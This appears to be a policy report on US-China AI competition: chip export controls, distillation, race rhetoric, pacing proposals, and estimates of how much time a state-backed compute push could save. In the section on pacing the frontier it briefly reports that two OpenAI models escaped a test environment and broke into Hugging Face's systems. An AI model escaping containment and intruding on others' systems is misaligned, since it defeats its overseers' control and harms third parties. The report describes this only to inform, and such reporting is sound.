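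Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company, but had fallen to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Its abilities were also uneven. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known weaknesses in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

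### Signs that the controls slow China

Chip shortages have made it harder for Chinese companies to serve their customers. Days after releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot acknowledged complaints that the model was very slow. Mint cites a report that DeepSeek delayed a model to avoid similar trouble.

Shortages may now be slowing training too. Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, rents much of its computing power abroad. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between major models to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas capacity (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). The same person thought that Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027, and that computing capacity within China could not make up the loss.

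This is a worst-case estimate. Moonshot may still get some capacity under licence or below the 750-chip limit, and it has been looking for more in Europe. The interval between releases is also an imperfect measure of progress, because a company that releases half as often may improve its model more each time.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that, with about 16 times as much training compute, the United States should lead China by 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling would add a little over three months. The actual lead is about six and a half months, half the predicted one. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a better one.

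### DeepSeek and the claim that the controls backfired

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones although the company had used far fewer advanced chips than usual. R1 is weak evidence about what Chinese developers can do without good American chips, though many people concluded from it that the controls had failed. DeepSeek said it had trained its latest model on H800s, which it could have bought legally until the United States banned them in 2023. It had also acquired at least 10,000 older Nvidia A100s by 2021.

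R1 is better evidence for another claim, that scarcity makes researchers more inventive. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 3 used roughly 100 times the training compute of the March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3, which came out at about the same time, but scored only slightly higher on Epoch's index (138.7 against 136.5). Swanson and Tobin think the controls accelerated Chinese efforts to do more with less.

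But companies with plenty of chips also want to save computing power. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which matched R1's score with about the same training compute. OpenAI faced no chip ban, although it may have learned from methods that DeepSeek had published. The controls might have brought these methods forward by some months, but companies would probably have developed them anyway.

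If scarcity did produce better methods, it may have helped American developers as well. DeepSeek publicly explained how it built its models, and Mint argues that chip shortages encourage Chinese companies to give their models away, because customers can then run them on somebody else's chips. An American company that adopts a Chinese method can use it with far more computing power, so export controls meant to slow China could bring transformative AI closer.

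The controls may also have hastened China's efforts to make its own chips, which were already under way. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, before even the 2015 ban on chips for its supercomputers. Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* puts the total spent through the fund at nearly $100 billion. But the controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. By late 2025 the Chinese government was also forcing AI companies to use domestic chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo said that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems could sustain long training runs. But if Huawei's output in 2028 is only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's, a new Chinese chip industry will add little to the world's supply this decade.

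### Copying through distillation

Distillation makes the lag hard to interpret because it lets a developer get some of the benefit of another company's computing power. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve an Alibaba model. Anyone can reuse such answers with far less computing power than it took to produce them.

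NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that this practice was mainstream in industry. Reuters concluded that distillation could weaken the effect of the chip controls, but could not reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

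Nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on distillation. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected campaigns by Chinese developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own design changes. The accusers have an interest in making Chinese progress look borrowed, and Moonshot has an interest in denying it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers a simpler explanation for Zhipu's success, which is that the company is very good at building models and has been doing it for years.

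If distillation does halve what would otherwise be a 13-month lag, American companies could widen their lead considerably by guarding their outputs, without any change in the chip rules. This may already be happening. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better defences against distillation were partly responsible.

### Why a before-and-after comparison is weak

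The effect of the controls is hard to separate from other changes by comparing Chinese progress before and after October 2022, because ChatGPT appeared only weeks later and investment in AI rose quickly in both China and the United States. Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models also starts in 2023, so it provides no baseline from before the controls.

The controls also took effect gradually. Companies stockpiled chips, bought H800s for another year and then rented what they could no longer buy. If the lag had stayed the same throughout, that could mean either that the controls don't work or that they had hardly begun to take effect.

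American officials also tend to tighten the rules when Chinese developers seem to be catching up, so new controls may coincide with strong Chinese models even if the controls slow China down. In July 2026, for example, the White House accused Moonshot of misusing Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. The rule on rented computing followed four months later.

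No country is a good comparison for China. The United States is a poor one because the controls may leave more chips for American developers and because Chinese developers learn from American models. European companies could buy Nvidia chips freely, but the French company Mistral's Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139.3 that DeepSeek's R1 had reached in January. Access to chips evidently isn't enough to produce a leading model, so Europe's results don't indicate how well China would have done without the controls.

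The rule of November 2026 could be a better test because it affects Chinese companies unequally. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do, according to Triolo, so they should fall behind if renting matters. Some operators can continue existing services without a licence until 17 February 2027, so the effect on new models may not be visible until later that year. This test is also flawed, because American companies strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that those defences mainly affect the later stages of training, while chip limits affect pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. The two effects may still be hard to separate, because the later stages now use a lot of computing power too. Qian's *Why the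 US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a projection that these later stages would use 55 per cent of the combined computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic by late 2026.

### What a slower follower does to the leader

If an American company is going to build transformative AI first, export controls that slow China would change when it arrives only if they also affected that company's pace.

The controls could make American developers faster by leaving them more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found that three million H200s, if the United States sold them to China in 2026, would exceed what China could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and the United States has roughly 24 million H100-equivalents. If American data centres got all three million chips instead, their capacity would grow by about as much as it normally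 does in seven weeks. The gain for advanced AI would be smaller, because companies use many of their chips for other purposes.

A weaker rival might also slow American developers. In some models of research races, a distant follower puts little pressure on the leader. But the American lead has varied between 4 and 14 months since 2023, and there is no sign that American companies slowed down when it was large. They kept buying more chips, as one would expect if they were mainly racing one another.

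Some supporters of export controls hope the United States will use a longer lead to slow down. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that American companies can delay by no more than their lead, because Chinese developers would overtake them if they waited longer. By this reasoning, the present lead would allow a delay of six or seven months. Anthropic thinks stricter controls and better defences against distillation could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months, though it competes with the Chinese companies and would benefit from both measures. The Institute for Progress also wants a longer lead, to give the United States more time to manage the risks of AI that does AI research.

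A longer American lead slows AI development only if somebody decides to use it that way, and fear of losing the lead may speed development up. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that after the release of Kimi K3, David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with too much regulation. The lead also grows if American developers go faster, so a government that wants a longer one has a reason to speed them up while it restricts China. On a trip to Washington, Qian was told by several people that the United States would be more comfortable slowing down if it were further ahead, but nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead it would have to be.

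## What governments and companies say and do in the name of the race

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Americans in defence and technology, some with a commercial interest, began to talk of a race. That year Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public funding so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

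A statement like Altman's may mean that fear of China drives American AI development, or only that citing this fear is useful. Decisions with known dates and effects help distinguish between these explanations.

### Washington's plans to win

In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned of China's progress and recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Under President Biden, a theory spread among officials that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would keep its lead permanently. As Biden left office, his senior staff told reporters on background that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning. This is better evidence of motive than a speech, although departing officials also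 like to make their record look deliberate.

In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* observed soon afterwards that the proposal had hardly influenced policy and that most American politicians simply wanted to keep a general technological lead. The 2025 order that launched the Genesis Mission did compare it to the Manhattan Project, but Genesis mostly applies AI to scientific problems.

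In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". It told agencies to look for rules that hinder AI, speed up permits for data centres, discourage states from passing AI laws and buy more AI for the government. The plan itself didn't repeal any rules. Trump had already revoked the most important federal one on his first day in office: Biden's 2023 order, which made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and David Sacks later argued that R1 proved Trump right. But R1 can't have caused the decision, because Trump's party had promised to revoke the order during the campaign.

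Trump's officials also disagree with Biden's about what winning means. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Sacks thinks the United States wins if the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad, even to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the resumed sale of Nvidia's H20 angered national security experts in Washington. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening of chip controls as a sign that the government has not consistently tried to race. Competing for customers brings American developers more revenue but gives them no particular reason to reach AGI sooner.

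### Companies and the China argument

Companies have cited competition with China to oppose regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), told the Senate that limits on facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill, SB 1047, would let China take the lead. The bill would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the Action Plan and cited it in support of every request, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes, a leading Republican and a leading Democrat both spoke of beating China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

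These appeals to competition with China don't show what persuaded anyone. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, but he mainly objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. Even without the China argument, he would have heard objections from companies that employ many Californians.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has studied this rhetoric for years. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one, which could itself encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. In a later essay, "The most dangerous fiction", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that almost nobody outside the West promotes the story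 of a race for global dominance. He also argued that the actual race to AGI is mainly among American companies, and the ownership of the world's AI chips supports this view.

"When the chips are down", published by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors in April 2026, examines how the technology industry used the story of a race to get what it wanted. The four followed the argument through advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress, and looked at who received contracts, made donations or moved into government. One of the co-authors set out the evidence in Transformer. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software to the military, warned that China was outspending or threatening the United States, and won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. Anthropic cited China in favour of tighter chip controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, said America would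 win by sharing its technology with the world.

The study's most useful finding is that companies drew opposite conclusions from the same danger. This suggests that the danger alone did not determine what they asked for, and their business interests predict their requests rather well. But people who sincerely fear China can also disagree about how to stay ahead. The study shows who made the argument and who gained from it, but not what Congress or the White House would have done without it. One co-author edits Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two research organisations that helped shape Biden's policy. The article discloses this and also criticises that policy.

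The argument can affect policy even if the people who make it don't believe it. In 1983 DARPA's director cited a Japanese threat he considered exaggerated when he asked Congress for money, and Congress provided it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. That isn't always true, since both chambers of Congress refused to fund the new AI supercomputers.

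### China's plans

China's main AI plan is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025. The government wants new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of the population or market by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promised to "explore development paths" for general AI, which commits it to little. China's top planning agency has compared AI to steam power and electricity, which benefit a country that uses them widely, whether or not it invented them.

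In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that AI was leading a new technological revolution and that China must master advanced chips and basic software. He also warned of unprecedented risks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites two other signs that Beijing takes the contest seriously. The state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of investment in AI, and the authorities told leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States.

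Chinese companies are more open about wanting superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a three-stage roadmap in which AI first learns from people, then acts on its own to assist them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Wu sees AGI as only the starting point. Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That is roughly $18 billion a year, or 4 per cent of what American companies were investing in early 2026. Alibaba rents out computers, so Wu had a commercial reason to predict that customers would need many more of them.

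Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They find neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor official talk of beating the United States to it, "at any rate in public". A government with a secret programme would also publish harmless plans, but two things would be difficult to hide. A national effort to build AGI would need the government to gather the country's scarce advanced chips in a few places, and Transformer reports no move to do so. A state that expected the first superintelligence to decide everything would also hardly let DeepSeek and Moonshot give their best models away.

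China's reasons for not racing are less clear. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that with fewer chips and less money, Chinese developers would be unwise to bet everything on larger models. Several prominent Chinese scientists also believe that AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world, so they would spend the money differently. If the chip shortage is the main reason, China's priorities could change when it ends.

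### Europe and Japan

European leaders talk mostly about catching up and depending less on others. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, rejected the idea that Europe was too late, saying the race was far from over. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, American developers produced 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese developers 15 and European developers 3. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes governments in many countries that want computing infrastructure free of American companies but also want to attract investment in AI.

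In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the EU's AI Act by up to 16 months, partly to help European companies compete. These rules cover sensitive uses of AI such as hiring and credit. The delay could let a bank use an AI system sooner, but that would not bring transformative AI noticeably closer.

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that promotes research and contains no penalties. The government was worried that the Japanese used AI less than people in other rich countries, and it wants Japan to be the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. Japan and the EU are both trying to depend less on the United States, an ally. They are adding customers for Nvidia's chips, but they are not racing in the strict sense, because neither sets its pace out of fear that another state will reach superintelligence first.

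### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in the essay "Situational Awareness" (2024). Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the Chinese Communist Party will realise this, compete in earnest, and could make its rule permanent if it wins. Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States has to build a trillion dollars' worth of computing and power capacity. With a healthy lead, the country could use some months of that lead to make superintelligence safe, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

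Rendall and colleagues object that China might go to war rather than let this happen, and that a monopoly on superintelligence could also produce an American dictator. They see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead to work on safety. After writing the essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and manages more than $1.5 billion. The fund gives Aschenbrenner a financial interest in the trillion-dollar programme, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

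The consultancy American Global Strategies argues in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* that whoever innovates and spreads its technology abroad fastest will win the race. It therefore recommends that the government support both, and warns against heavy-handed attempts to preserve the lead.

People who want to race can accept much of what Ó hÉigeartaigh says about China today and still argue that the United States may have to prepare for what China could do, because a government can change its plans in a month while a data centre takes years to build. Chinese developers are also only six or seven months behind, and if one of them built AGI for profit, the state could take it over. These are serious arguments for keeping a lead, but that doesn't necessarily require going faster. They also ignore how American preparations affect China. When the Action Plan came out, Samm Sacks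 was at an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening words about global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

Trump's order on AI and security shows how hard it is to tell from a stated reason what caused a decision. The White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May 2026. Under the draft, developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, note that the drafters explicitly ruled out any mandatory licence. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want anything to get in the way of that lead.

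Others explained the cancellation differently. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had spoken to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become compulsory, slow American AI and give China the lead. People who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend the signing.

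Twelve days later Trump signed an order after all. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that it allows 30 days for a review. China's position had not changed in the meantime, so fear of China alone can't explain why Trump first refused and then agreed. It could explain why the review became shorter, but so could a dislike of regulation or the wishes of the companies. Any of these motives would have led Trump to cite the lead over China, because it is the one reason that few American politicians dispute.

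Even if China was the only reason for the change, it saved at most 60 days per model, and only for developers that volunteered. It also affected only public release. During a review, a company can still use its new model to develop the next one.

### Decisions that delayed models

Later in 2026, the US government and the companies made several decisions that slowed things down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the government's interventions, and *I Love Technology but I Love People More* (Republic World) reports the pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic.

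| Decision in 2026 | Reason given | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, summer | Compliance with export controls | Several weeks without access |
| OpenAI delays full access to GPT-5.6, summer | Officials' concern about its capabilities | Later release, in restricted tiers |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models, September | Safety and security work | Not stated |
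| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model, autumn | Security and alignment work | At least six weeks |

Officials used export controls designed mainly against China to take models from Anthropic, an American company, off the market. A policy that came out of rivalry therefore delayed a product. The suspension probably had little effect on research, since Anthropic could still develop other models. The pauses in training matter more for the arrival of transformative AI because they directly postpone the next generation of models.

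NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that it could not tell whether rival laboratories were following similar standards. Accepting that disadvantage makes OpenAI's concern about safety more credible than a statement alone would. Fear of competitors did not stop the company from pausing, at least in a limited way.

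This doesn't mean that rivalry slowed AI down overall in 2026, because delays are usually announced, while a company that skips a safety test for fear of a competitor has good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Appeals to pace the frontier

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, in case AI that builds its own successors advances faster than people can control. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.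 The signatories did not estimate how much of that pressure comes from commercial competition and how much from rivalry between states.

Counts of the signatories differ, mainly because the list kept growing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 signatures copied on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan counted more than 1,200 the next day, and Notebookcheck later found 1,293. Anthropic's staff supplied 533 of the first-day signatures, or 47 per cent, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. The other 18 signatories worked elsewhere, including John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, whose name came first.

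Dario Amodei signed as head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed. Altman is not among the prominent names at the top of the list, but he told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the text, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Zuckerberg published a rival manifesto on the same day, arguing that the best protection was to give everyone access to superintelligence. The signatures show that many senior researchers are worried, but they don't commit the companies to anything.

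In September Amodei called for AI development to slow down, and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Trump played down the idea and wrote that whoever wins AI, wins. Companies that don't trust one another need a common rule to slow down, and a government that fears China may refuse to impose one. This may be the most important way rivalry between states affects the pace of development. But Trump had other reasons to refuse, and the companies' motives are also open to suspicion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports critics' fear that strict rules would protect the largest developers, which already have the lawyers and security teams to comply.

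### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor what its models do.

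OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that no developer could go below without new safeguards.

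Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested the measure a week earlier, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but warned that developers could easily game the measure. They might also shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity.

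In a plan published hours before OpenAI's, Amodei proposed using the law to control the pace of AI development. Public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. If each generation took six months to develop, the wait would lengthen the cycle by between a third and a half. This would delay an intelligence explosion far more than a 30-day review before release, because it would interrupt the feedback loop in which models help develop their successors.

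### Congress and talks with China

Congress has not passed a law that would let the government block dangerous models, but Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican supporter, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months. House Republican leaders had a different priority in March 2026, when they promised to enact Trump's national framework for AI. Salcedo (2026), in *Johnson Says GOP to Work With Democrats to Implement AI Policy*, quotes their aim to "beat China in the global AI race".

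The argument has been less effective in the states. Trump warned them not to regulate AI, but within months lawmakers of both parties were doing so (Levy, 2026, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*). In September the sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI called on developers to pace their work.

An agreement between the United States and China would test the race argument most directly, since it would remove the fear that the other side will carry on. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025, days after the Action Plan appeared. According to Whelan in *Every penny of available Apple cash needed to back Irish AI development*, Li said the organisation should keep AI from becoming a game for a few countries and companies. A country that cannot buy the best chips naturally favours sharing, so the proposal is weak evidence about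 whether China would accept limits on its own developers.

The Trump administration has argued that international rules would put the United States at a disadvantage against China, though The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported signs that this view was softening. In the spring of 2026 the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Bessent had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Talks on that basis might lead to shared safety research or warnings about accidents, but China is unlikely to accept a limit on the pace of AI development that only Washington can set.

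## Estimates of how many years a race could save

If rivalry leads a government to pay for extra computing power, transformative AI could arrive earlier. The spending would save only the time developers would have taken to get the same amount of computing power without state help. That time would be short because computing power is already growing so quickly.

### From computing power to years

Suppose that the training compute of the largest models multiplies by a factor g every year, and that a state makes k times as much available at once. Without the state, developers would need s years to reach that amount, where gˢ = k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

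years saved = ln k / ln g.

If a state provides ten times more training compute while compute is growing fourfold a year, it saves ln 10 / ln 4, or 1.7 years. If growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, the same boost saves 2.5 years, because developers would have taken longer to reach that level on their own.

| Training compute with state help | Time saved if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Time saved if compute grows fourfold a year |
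|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent more | 5 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Twice as much | 9 months | 6 months |
| 10 times as much | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 100 times as much | 5 years | 3.3 years |

Saving five years would take almost 100 times more compute at the slower growth rate and about 1,000 times more at the faster one. The main public AI and chip programmes in the United States, China, Europe and Japan cost about 7 per cent as much each year as American investment in AI infrastructure. Even if all that money bought extra training compute, it would save only about four weeks at the slower growth rate.

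Which growth rate to use is uncertain. In 2024 Epoch AI found that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. In 2025 it thought fivefold growth might continue for another year or two, although OpenAI's total stock of computing power was growing only 2.2-fold a year. Training compute can grow faster than the stock for a while if a company uses a larger share of its chips for training, but that share can't exceed 100 per cent. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a more recent figure, a guess that training Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, took about 10²⁷ operations. That is almost 50 times the total for GPT-4 three years earlier, or growth of about 3.5-fold a year.

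### Progress from better algorithms

The formula works only for progress that comes from computing power. Developers also find better algorithms, which give the same result with fewer operations. Suppose algorithms cut the compute a model needs to a third of the previous year's level every year, while the compute available grows fourfold. Progress is then equivalent to twelvefold annual growth in compute, and a tenfold boost saves ln 10 / ln 12 years, or about 11 months, instead of 1.7 years.

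Eleven months is probably too low for this example, because extra compute would also speed up work on new algorithms, which researchers need chips to test. But good ideas can make up for a lack of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about a sixth of the compute that xAI had used for Grok 3 half a year earlier.

Nobody has a reliable current figure for the share of progress that comes from algorithms, but OpenAI's perplexity scores suggest that it has been large. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, so most of the gains must have come from the later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph of the scores is a measurement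 artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. The later stages of training also use a lot of compute, so not all of the gains from them come from better algorithms.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. These mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If one new method can change the trend this much, a forecast based on chips alone could easily be wrong by a year or more in either direction.

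### An AI Manhattan Project

In July 2025, Berg and Ho published the best-known estimate of what a state could achieve, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). They imagined a US government project, like the one a congressional commission had proposed, that would pool private companies' chips and spend as large a share of GDP as the Apollo programme did at its peak. They estimated that by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend, the project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4.

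Berg and Ho calculated the size of the training run in two ways. The first assumes that the project spends Apollo's peak share of GDP, which would now be $244 billion a year, for three years. It also assumes that 80 per cent of the money goes on hardware and that a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power each year. If the chips run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second extends the trend in Nvidia's American sales, which gives 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

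The two results are close because, as Berg and Ho point out, companies were already on course to spend about $244 billion a year. The project would therefore get ahead mainly by taking chips from many owners and using them to train one model. Pooling alone would give the largest developer four to five times more compute, which Berg and Ho think is worth about a year. The formula gives a similar figure, 1.0 to 1.2 years at fourfold growth. But training one model on every chip for 100 days would leave none for paying customers or other experiments.

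Companies have since spent more than Berg and Ho imagined the government spending. American investment in AI infrastructure reached about $440 billion a year in early 2026, and the United States already has roughly 24 million H100-equivalents, a year before the project was supposed to have 27 million. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions about speed, these chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. If the guess about Mythos Preview is right, that is 160 times what Anthropic used to train it. A government that seized every chip could therefore still train a far larger model than any company can, but it would no longer need the extra money in the plan.

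The estimate for electricity now looks too low. Berg and Ho thought that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They expected the government to secure this power easily, since the United States was planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027 and the president can use the Defense Production Act to give national projects priority for equipment. But the large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks need almost a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which would make the total about 26 gigawatts. Berg and Ho apparently assumed that chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed draw only 40 per cent of their full power. Newer chips will be more efficient, but the project would probably have to spread the training over many sites.

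Berg and Ho also list reasons why the project might not save two years. A war over Taiwan might persuade Congress to pay for it but also cut off the supply of chips. Developers also do trial runs before a much larger training run, and they can't do all of them at once. GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer and needed more people than expected, perhaps partly for this reason. The two years also refer only to computing power. If computing power grows fourfold a year, two years of growth is a 16-fold increase. If algorithms were also improving threefold a year, the same increase would bring AI forward by about 13 months.

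### How long construction takes

The formula assumes that the extra computing power is available immediately, but building it takes time. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that larger investments take longer to deliver, and that this will slow the growth of compute.

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
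| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase adds about a year. Investors also prefer to see whether one generation of machines earns money before they pay for the next, so longer construction delays their decisions too. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. At the growth rate of the time, it would have had a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected these delays to push that back to about 2035. There is little sign of the slowdown yet, since the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026.

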